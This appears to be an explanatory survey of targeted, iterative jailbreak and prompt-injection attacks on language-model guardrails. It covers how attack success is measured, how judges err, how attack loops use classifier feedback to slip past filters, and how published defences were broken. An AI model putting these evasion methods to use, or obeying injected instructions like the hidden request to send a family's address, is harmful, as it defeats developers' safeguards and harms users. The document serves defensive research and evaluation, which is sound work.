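# Targeted iterative attacks on language model guardrails, and whether they can be defended against as a whole

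## What guardrails are and how attacks on them are measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants that answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act for the user by sending emails or editing files. People can misuse some of these abilities to cause harm, so developers add guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a model from producing a given kind of output or taking a given kind of action. Developers can train a guardrail into the model or place it around the model.

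An iterative attack uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, unlike an attack that tries a known trick once. A targeted attack counts as successful only if it produces one specified behaviour, such as a usable answer to a particular dangerous question. An attacker who combines the two can keep working on a single guardrail until time or money runs out. This raises the question of whether developers can defend a model as a whole or can only repair one weakness after another.

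### Layers of protection

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes three layers of protection against the use of GPT-6 Astra for cyberattacks: refusals trained into the model, safety classifiers in the system around it, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic takes a similar approach with its Claude models, and also counts writing usage policies and testing outputs among its layers. Many services add system instructions, which are text that the developer puts before the user's message to state what the assistant is for and what it must not do.

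Suppose a parent asks an assistant which cleaning products should never be stored together. The request is harmless, but a good answer has to mention toxic gases, so the exchange resembles ones the guardrails are meant to stop. In a typical service, the request first goes through a safety classifier. This is a separate model, often much smaller than the assistant, that screens requests or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It gives the parent's request a low score and lets it through. The service then combines the request with its system instructions and sends both to the assistant.

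What the model does next depends on its training. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) divides training into pre-training on a large dataset, fine-tuning on more specific examples, and a stage in which human feedback refines the responses. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, happens after pre-training. If it has gone well, the model answers the parent and warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. A second classifier then checks the answer and does not block it.

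Account measures draw on more than a single exchange. OpenAI scans users' content and behaviour with automated tools, reviews flagged accounts in context, and can revoke access. Anthropic advises businesses that build on Claude to store an identifier with each request so they can trace a violation to one user. These measures can also change how the model responds. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged the user as a potential high risk. The parent has not been flagged and does not notice these measures.

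The service would also have failed if it had refused to answer the parent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a defence can trivially make a model safe by refusing every request, so a fair test must also measure usefulness. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that one detector cut the usefulness of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a benchmark of assistant tasks from 74% to 39%.

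### Attackers and their access

A jailbreak is any input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make it act against the user's intent. For example, a parent might ask an assistant to compare cupboard locks, and a shop's page might contain hidden text telling the assistant to send the family's address to a stranger.

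Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks as usually aiming at content that could harm the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking private data or deleting files. A check for dangerous content may miss a prompt injection that asks for an ordinary act, such as sending an email, so a guardrail against prompt injection has to determine whose instruction the model is following.

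Attackers also differ in their access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues define three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient indicates how a small change to the input would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output, so the attacker can use it to choose which changes to try. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access and, as Rando and colleagues point out, can also alter the model itself.

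The other two levels are forms of black-box access, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Some services return the generated text along with the probability the model gave each possible next piece of text. An attacker can use these probabilities to tell that an attempt came closer to working even though the model still refused. At the most restricted level, the attacker sees only the generated text, as most chatbot users do.

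An attacker's success does not rise in proportion to their access to the model. An attacker can adjust the pixels of an image by tiny amounts, but words are discrete, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over the text directly. Still, a defence that withstands attackers who see only text may fail against one who has the weights, so a result means little unless the researchers state which level of access they tested.

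### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) points out that published figures give the share of goals the attack achieved, not, as the name suggests, the share of attempts that succeeded. A goal is typically one harmful request from a test set. Two studies can therefore both report an attack success rate but measure different things, depending on the requests they chose, the number of attempts they allowed and the judge that decided what counted as success.

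The requests are not always harmful, which makes a high success rate on some sets weak evidence of danger. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests, each meant to violate the usage policies of large providers. The study that published the set reported that models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were not violations.

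Sets with more plainly harmful requests can also give different figures. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, tested one model on requests from two benchmarks, using the same attacks and judge. The model failed to refuse 58% of the time on one benchmark and 43% on the other. Adjusting for topic reduced the gap to 11 points, which chance could explain.

The number of attempts can matter far more. Suppose a hypothetical test covers 100 harmful behaviours and an attack succeeds on 5% of attempts overall. If each attempt at a behaviour succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The table shows the expected share of behaviours on which the attack succeeds at least once, for three ways the 5% could be spread across behaviours.

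| How success is spread over the 100 behaviours | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 succeed on 5% of attempts | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 50 succeed on 10% of attempts, 50 never do | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 succeed every time, 95 never do | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The average success rate per attempt therefore does not determine the success rate per behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 models. As they made the model's answers more random, the average rate per attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. This share rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success on each attempt to a small chance, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

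Published comparisons have overlooked differences in the number of attempts. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an established one scored 31%. The original researchers had drawn 392 responses per request for the new attack and kept the most promising, but had drawn only one for the older attack. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore cannot show which attack was better.

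The success rates per attempt and per behaviour can be far apart. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, under 1% of submissions succeeded against some combinations of model and defence, yet in every scenario at least one participant succeeded. An attacker who wants one specific behaviour and can keep trying will care about the rate per behaviour. The rate per attempt indicates how many failures are likely before a success, and therefore how much evidence the attacker leaves for the provider to find.

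Attack results are also hard to compare over time. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it and patch them against newly reported attacks. Two studies of the same product a few months apart may therefore have tested different systems.

### How automated judges go wrong

For prompt injection, a program can often verify success directly, for example by checking whether an email was sent. These checks can fail, and Nasr and colleagues needed people to settle appeals in their contest when that happened. Direct checks are seldom possible for jailbreaks because, as Rando and colleagues stress, "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched responses for set phrases. Most studies now use another language model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded, because automated attacks produce more responses than people can read.

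Judges miss successful attacks. Bin Safi gave the same 900 responses to eight judges with the same instructions, and the share marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figures came from small models that researchers like to use because they are free to run. These models tended to label compliant answers as evasive, particularly when the attack had presented the request as fiction or history. On a second set of 900, one small judge found no compliance but still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of responses, because most of the responses were plain refusals.

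The study mainly compares judges with each other, so it does not establish which was right. Human annotators rated a small sample of the first set and put compliance at about 27%, which gives some support to the higher estimates. A researcher who relied on the judge with the lowest estimate could have declared a vulnerable model safe.

Judges also count failed attacks as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 responses to attacks and found them on average only slightly better than chance. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy over all the responses an attack produces would be higher, because the human labellers saw only those that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the refusals that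 are easy to judge. The labels also recorded only whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a low success rate. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 5% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 10% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 14%, and most of the flagged attempts will be failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two models with the same true rate can appear to differ in safety merely because the judge makes different mistakes on each, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both.

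Sampling more responses produces more false alarms as well as more real successes. An attack may sample thousands of responses, and many studies count it as successful on a behaviour if the judge flags just one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling ranked first before correction for false alarms and last afterwards. The paper also found that evaluations are more reliable when researchers collect several flagged responses per behaviour before declaring success.

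This problem is worse when the judge's score steers the attack, because the search keeps whatever raises the score, including outputs the judge wrongly rates as harmful. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks earned a high score by repeating a string many times in its own prompt. This made the model more likely to echo the string but gave no meaningful evidence about how robust the defence was. Because of cases like this, they checked their successful attacks by hand. Judges can be very easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when asked to mark answers as correct or incorrect, accepted replies consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. That experiment tested judgements of correctness, not harm, but it suggests that a search may need only a very simple trick to fool a judge of harm.

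The same weakness can make a defence look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, a defence that uses the judge as its output filter. It blocks every response that the judge would label unsafe, so the judge scores no attack as successful, even if some attacks produced harmful text that the judge cannot detect.

### Four views on a general defence

A holistic defence would work against any attack method and protect against any behaviour an attacker tries to elicit. Some researchers believe no guardrail can withstand a determined attacker who studies it and adapts. Others think developers can train models to resist attacks nobody foresaw. A narrower position is that dedicated classifiers can protect against a few grave dangers, even if the rest of the model's behaviour remains open to attack. A fourth view is that the defence must come from the service around the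 model, through monitoring accounts and traffic and limiting what a successful attacker can do.

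## How an iterative attack is aimed at one behaviour

The four views differ over how a defence would fare against someone who keeps looking for an input that works. Researchers treat this search as an optimisation problem. They define a score *S*(*x*) for how close an input *x* comes to producing the target behaviour, and look for the input with the highest score:

*x*\* = arg max *S*(*x*), over every input *x* the attacker is able to send

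Here "arg max" means the input that gives the maximum, not the maximum itself. The search changes only the input, not the model. The outcome depends on how well the score matches the attacker's real goal and how much of the score the attacker can observe.

### From image labels to text

The approach comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published attacks that searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The success of a targeted attack was easy to check by seeing whether the classifier gave the chosen label.

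Researchers can seldom check jailbreaks of language models this directly. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend testing one type of harm at a time. Some benchmarks, for example, count copyright violations as successful attacks, so a model whose developer never trained it to withhold copyrighted text looks easy to attack even though no guardrail has failed.

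In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published some of the first optimised attacks on chat models. They avoided having to define harm by trying to make the model produce a fixed piece of text.

### Two ways to score an attempt

Suppose a developer has told a cooking assistant never to give dessert recipes, and a user wants one for chocolate cake. The user could pick the words a compliant answer would probably start with, call them *y*, and score each input by how likely the model is to produce them:

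*S*(*x*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*)

The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum without changing which input is best. This score is convenient because almost every edit to the input changes it slightly, even while the model still refuses.

However, the assistant might produce the chosen opening and then explain that it cannot help with desserts. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. The search had found an input that gave the chosen opening a probability of over 60%, but the model continued with a harmless answer. The score also doesn't count a full recipe that starts with different words. Researchers often use the same opening for every model, although models phrase their answers differently.

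Geisler and colleagues call this kind of score inconsistent because raising it does not always make the attack stronger, so even a perfect search could end with an input that fails. A defence that resists such a search may therefore be much weaker than it looks. When they changed an existing attack to maximise a judge's rating instead, its success rate on one defended Llama 3 model rose from 2% to 50%.

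The fixed text is less of a problem when the attacker wants one exact output. For example, a prompt injection might aim to make an assistant send a particular email, and the command that sends it has only a few possible forms.

The other common score is the average rating that a judge would give the model's responses:

*S*(*x*) = E[*R*(*y*)], where *y* is a response drawn at random from those the model gives to *x*

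*R*(*y*) is the judge's rating of a response, from 0 to 1. If each rating equals the true probability that the response is harmful, then *S*(*x*) is the probability that the input leads to a harmful response. This measure is much closer to what the attacker wants, and any successful answer counts towards it, however the answer begins.

This score can mislead the search because it depends on a judge. Suppose the judge rates a full cake recipe 1, a vague description of baking 0.3 and a refusal 0. An input that produces the recipe 2% of the time and the vague description 8% of the time scores 0.044. Another input that produces the vague description 20% of the time but never the recipe scores 0.06, so the search would select it instead. Judges also tend to rate whether a response looks compliant rather than whether it would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier studies in which a large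 share of apparent jailbreaks contained invented or useless instructions.

Estimating the average also takes many queries, because the attacker has to sample several responses to each input. At the start of a search, almost all responses are refusals, so most inputs score close to zero and the attacker has little information to guide the search.

With either score, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Schwinn and colleagues describe an attack as giving a lower bound on the highest possible score, because a better input may exist. Finding that maximum is computationally intractable in most practical cases. For some small image classifiers, researchers can also prove an upper bound, which guarantees that no change within set limits will succeed. Most of these methods have not scaled to large datasets, and language models are even harder because of their size and the variety of possible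 text.

### The loop and its four families

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described most adaptive attacks as repeating four steps they named Propose, Score, Select and Update. The attacker proposes one or more candidate inputs, scores them by sending them to the system, selects the most promising, and updates what it uses to produce the next candidates. This may be the text itself, a stored pool of earlier attempts, or the weights of a model that writes the attacks.

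Defenders can run the same loop on their own systems and automate much of it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a tool that runs an attacker model against a target model, scores the responses and logs every attempt. The tool made hundreds of thousands of attempts on two of Anthropic's models, covering 7,826 harmful requests.

Nasr and colleagues divide the attacks into four families. For each family, the table shows what the attacker needs to observe and how reliable the attacks have been against language models.

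| Family | Feedback it needs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model's weights, or gradients computed from them | Low, and costly to run |
| Reinforcement learning | Responses and a graded score | Often high, but the attacker may learn to exploit errors in the score |
| Search | Responses and a graded score or written comments | Often high, but varies between runs |
| Human | Whatever a person can read or watch | Highest for a large group, uneven between individuals |

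Gradient attacks are unreliable because words are discrete. The attack treats each word as a list of numbers and works out how to change those numbers to raise the score, but it then has to replace the result with a real word, which may have a quite different effect. The early method from Zou and colleagues took 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). That figure is from 2023 and does not show how many queries an attack needs now. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences they tested.

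This unreliability also deprived researchers of a useful check on their tests. In image research, an attacker with no limits could always succeed by replacing the picture with a different one, so if a defence survived an unlimited attack, the test was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that even unlimited automated attacks on language models often fail without considerable manual work. When a defence survives one, researchers cannot easily tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

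In a reinforcement learning attack, the attacker is a model, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker do badly at first against one defence, then find a handful of inputs that partly worked and rapidly refine them. Against other defences, the score rose more smoothly. Testers who stopped during the early rounds could have concluded that the first defence was secure.

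Developers also use this family of attacks. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model improves through repeated contests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate OpenAI tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded at an average rate of 3.77%.

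A low success rate for a trained attacker is more reassuring if the attacks are varied. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker model wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours in every round of training. From the first round, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of valid attacks. An attacker that learns mainly from its successes may therefore concentrate on a few weaknesses and leave others untested.

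Search attacks keep a pool of earlier attempts and use another model to write new versions of some of them based on feedback, without changing any model's weights. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. Because results varied widely between runs, they expect several separate searches to do better than one. They tried two search algorithms and doubt that the choice matters much, so a defence built to stop one would probably not stop the other.

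People still did better as a group. Nasr and colleagues' contest shared 29 scenarios with the search attack, and the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. They also had plenty of feedback, since they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions as it worked. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

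An attacker can choose among the families, which matters more for a claim of general protection than how the families differ. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence robust if any version of the loop defeats it, and they stress that surviving every version would not prove it robust.

### What each attempt tells the attacker

All of these methods except gradient attacks depend on what the system reveals after each attempt. To see how much this can matter, suppose a book forum has a filter that blocks any post scoring above 0.50 for giving away an ending. A member writes a post that scores 0.80. Ten phrases in it raise the score, and the member can think of two ways to reword each one. For each phrase, one rewording lowers the score by 0.03 and the other has no effect, but the member does not know which is which.

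If the forum displays the score, the member can test one rewording at a time. A drop from 0.80 to 0.77 means the rewording helped, and no change means the other wording is the right choice. Ten useful changes lower the score to 0.50, so the post gets through after ten or eleven revisions.

If the forum instead shows only the word "blocked", the member still gets the same message after nine useful changes, when the score is 0.53, and can't tell which changes helped. Only one of the 2^10, or 1,024, ways to word the ten phrases gets through, so finding it by trial and error would take about 512 attempts on average.

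Hiding the score makes this attack take roughly fifty times as long. Nasr and colleagues say the same applies to real searches, because an attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded cannot build on promising candidates and is close to searching at random. Providers should therefore be reluctant to show users a classifier's score or explain in detail which part of a request triggered it.

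A useful assistant cannot avoid giving attackers feedback, because its replies are feedback. A response that answers half the question suggests that the attacker is getting closer, and Nasr and colleagues used a separate model to score such responses from 1 to 10. Providers also have good reasons to tell people when a guardrail has acted. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model and notifies the user. Without the notice, someone with a legitimate request would not know why the answer was worse.

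An attacker who makes many attempts can also succeed when the only feedback is whether each request was flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack got past some of the strongest deployed classifiers this way, though it triggered many flags in the process. Similarly, the member in the forum example who sees only "blocked" eventually gets through, but leaves hundreds of blocked posts for a moderator to notice.

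Some researchers have tried giving attackers misleading scores instead of none. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) altered an image classifier's scores so that an attacker who followed them would search in the wrong direction. The protected classifier still labelled 81% of images correctly after an ordinary attack of 100 queries. Accuracy fell to 57% when the attacker knew about the defence and searched in the opposite direction. A revised version that made the scores rise and fall kept accuracy at about 76% against this reversed search.

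*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) tested a newer defence of this type against an attacker who sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a false trail. The defence did worst against this attacker but still matched the 2022 method. In both cases the same people designed the defence and the attack, so a different attacker might find a better countermeasure. The approach also does not carry over easily to chat assistants, where the attacker can ignore the scores and read the replies.

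Restricting feedback makes sense in a public service, but in a test it makes the defence look better than it is. *PIPES* (2026) deliberately gave its attacker far more feedback than a real one would normally get. After each failure, the attacker could read the assistant's reasoning, the actions it had proposed, and the defence's verdicts and reasoning. This follows an old rule in computer security that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. If a defence holds only because attackers lack feedback, a leak or an unguarded copy of the model could undo it. The attacker had at most ten attempts per case, so the test covers a well-informed attacker but not a very persistent one.

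### How chances add up over many attempts

Some attackers try many variations without adjusting anything. If each of *N* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is one minus the chance that all fail, or 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding if *p* = 0.01 and a 10% chance if *p* = 0.001.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If a defence cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693, about ten times as many. That may deter someone who pays for each attempt or risks losing an account, but it will not stop someone who can try thousands of times unnoticed.

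The same calculation applies to testers. If they make 100 attempts at one behaviour and none succeeds, *p* could still be 0.001, since 100 failures in a row would then happen 90% of the time. Ruling out such a small chance takes thousands of attempts at that behaviour.

In practice *p* differs between behaviours, so extra attempts unlock fewer of them than they would if every behaviour had the average *p*. The attacker unlocks the easy behaviours early, so a growing share of those left are hard.

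The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, the rates would be about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The reported rates are lower, so either some cases must have been much harder than others or later attempts must have added less than independent ones would have.

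The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts, so a single success rate for a model would obscure differences between settings. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in which an attack on a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, compared with 57.1% when additional safeguards were in place.

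More recent figures are lower. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the rate within 15 attempts was 16.5%. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a different benchmark, so comparing them with these does not measure the improvement between the two models. The newer figures also cover only 15 attempts, so they do not show what would happen after thousands.

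Extending such figures to more attempts requires knowing how *p* is spread across behaviours, especially close to zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attacks using 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance of surviving shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The share of all requests that survived shrank much more slowly and followed a power law, roughly proportional to *N*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*. If *b* were 0.5, halving the surviving share would take four times as many attempts.

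The two results are compatible because a few requests with extremely low *p* keep the average up. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the distribution of *p* near zero has the shape *p*^(*b* − 1). One small Llama 3 model did not follow the pattern because the attack eventually succeeded on every request, leaving no hard cases.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the power law is exact. In experiments with up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open models (3 to 9 billion parameters), the exponent *b* drifted as the number of attempts grew. In Biroli's model, *b* drifts upwards, so a forecast that fixes it after the first hundred attempts would underestimate how many requests later succeed and make the language model look safer than it is. The work is a single-author preprint, and its results may not carry over to the largest systems.

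The chances of an attacker who wants one specific behaviour depend on *p* for that behaviour, not on the average. If that *p* is one in 100,000, 10,000 independent attempts give only about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who would be satisfied with any harmful answer can pick the easiest request on the list. A defence could therefore stop most targeted attacks and still fail a test that counts any success.

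None of these formulas properly describes an iterative attack, because its attempts are not independent. Biroli excludes such attacks from the model for this reason. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. This chance was zero for the forum member's first nine attempts and then jumped, because the forum member could see scores, but it stays at zero for an attacker who keeps rewording an idea that will never work. A success rate from independent attempts can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure.

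### Three meanings of "targeted"

People use "targeted" to mean three things, which don't always occur together. In the first sense, the user's goal is one behaviour, such as the recipe for chocolate cake in the cooking example. This sense comes from the image research, and "targeted attack" always has this sense here.

"Targeted" can also refer to the guardrail an attack is designed to defeat. The user may study one guardrail, such as a classifier that reads requests, and design inputs to get past it. Such an attack is adaptive, whatever behaviour the user wants. If that classifier was the only thing stopping the assistant from discussing desserts, defeating it could make many recipes available that the user never asked for.

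Finally, "targeted" can describe the result. An input may work only for chocolate cake, or it may make the assistant give any dessert recipe. Either can happen whether the user was searching for one recipe or for a general method. Experiments are needed to measure how often success carries over to other requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by their results. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through, and calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers should have blocked but that lies within this margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of them.

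Suppose the cooking assistant's classifier also blocks recipes for sweet breads because they resemble desserts. An input that gets a banana bread recipe past the classifier would be a minor jailbreak. One that works only for the chocolate cake recipe would be narrow, and one that works for every dessert recipe would be universal. Even the universal jailbreak might not help with anything else the assistant refuses to do.

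Whether a jailbreak counts as minor or narrow depends on where the developer has set the margin. With a wider margin, the classifiers block more harmless requests, so more of the jailbreaks that people find will count as minor. The number of minor jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of how safe a model is. An outsider who doesn't know where the margin is may also find it hard to check the developer's label.

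Such labels have already caused disagreement. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, and later said it considered all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote on 26 June that the exact severity was still contested.

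## The view that no guardrail can hold against a determined attacker

Some researchers believe that an attacker who studies a guardrail and keeps adapting will eventually get past it. They point to a long record of published defences that other researchers later broke, and to proofs that, under certain assumptions, a perfect guardrail cannot exist.

The claim has a weak and a strong form, and only the strong form would make a general defence hopeless. The weak form is that every guardrail makes some mistakes, which few developers would dispute. The strong form is that an attacker who wants one specific behaviour can use the resources they have to get it from any guarded model.

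### Image defences that later failed

The evidence for this view begins with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many ways to detect or resist such pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined in 2017.

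A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that were claimed to withstand white-box attackers, all from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". An attacker normally uses the gradient to work out how to change each pixel, but in these defences it was missing, random or too unstable to use. The attacker's search then got stuck, so the defence looked strong even though images that would fool the classifier still existed.

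Athalye and colleagues estimated a usable gradient in other ways. For example, when a defence cleaned up the picture in a step that had no gradient, they calculated the gradient as if that step had left the picture unchanged. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing the share of pictures classified correctly to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, reducing it to 55%.

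It can be hard to tell whether a defence has removed its weak points or only hidden them. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. Extra access should never make an attacker worse off, so this pattern suggests that the white-box attack is relying on a misleading gradient.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacks against itself. One of them still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its claims. They also left out two defences with mathematical guarantees. So even this study did not find that every defence fails.

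Researchers responded by testing their defences harder. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen of the newer defences and got past all of them using existing techniques. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of a classifier with no defence. The original tests had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

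Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences before they knew the results and reported every result, so they did not select only the defences that failed. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. At the time, breaking a defence took a skilled person who had read the paper and studied the code.

This record is strong evidence that a claim of robustness deserves little trust until capable outsiders have tried to refute it, but weaker evidence that no defence can work. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Failures are therefore much easier to establish than successes, and a long list of failures would build up even if some defences were good. A published defence also stays fixed while attackers study it, whereas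 a company can change a defence it operates.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues extended the earlier work on image classifiers to language models. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tramèr was a member, and so was Carlini, who had worked on all the image studies above. They tested twelve defences of four kinds.

Prompting defences add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording chosen by an optimisation program to prevent harmful answers. Training defences use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. Filters are classifiers placed around the model to catch attacks.

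The fourth kind of defense relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring a piece of text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text probably contains instructions that interfered. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material it read, not from the user.

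The table shows the results of the most successful automated attack on each defence. Except for Data Sentinel, the figures are the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, not the share of attempts.

| Kind | Defence | Type of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreak | 98% |
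| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
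| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

Most of the defences had looked nearly perfect in their original tests. The reported attack success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2% on a benchmark's fixed list of attacks, compared with 96% for the adaptive search. On the same benchmark, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Data Sentinel had reportedly missed almost no attacks, but an adaptive attacker could redirect the model about as well as without the defence. A low success rate on a fixed list is therefore very weak evidence of how a defence will perform when the attacker can respond.

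The human contest drew more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. As a group, they succeeded in every scenario that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, with far fewer attempts.

These rates are close to a worst case because Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The 71% rate against PIGuard means the search failed in 29% of cases. An attacker who needed one of those cases to succeed would have had to find a better attack or give up.

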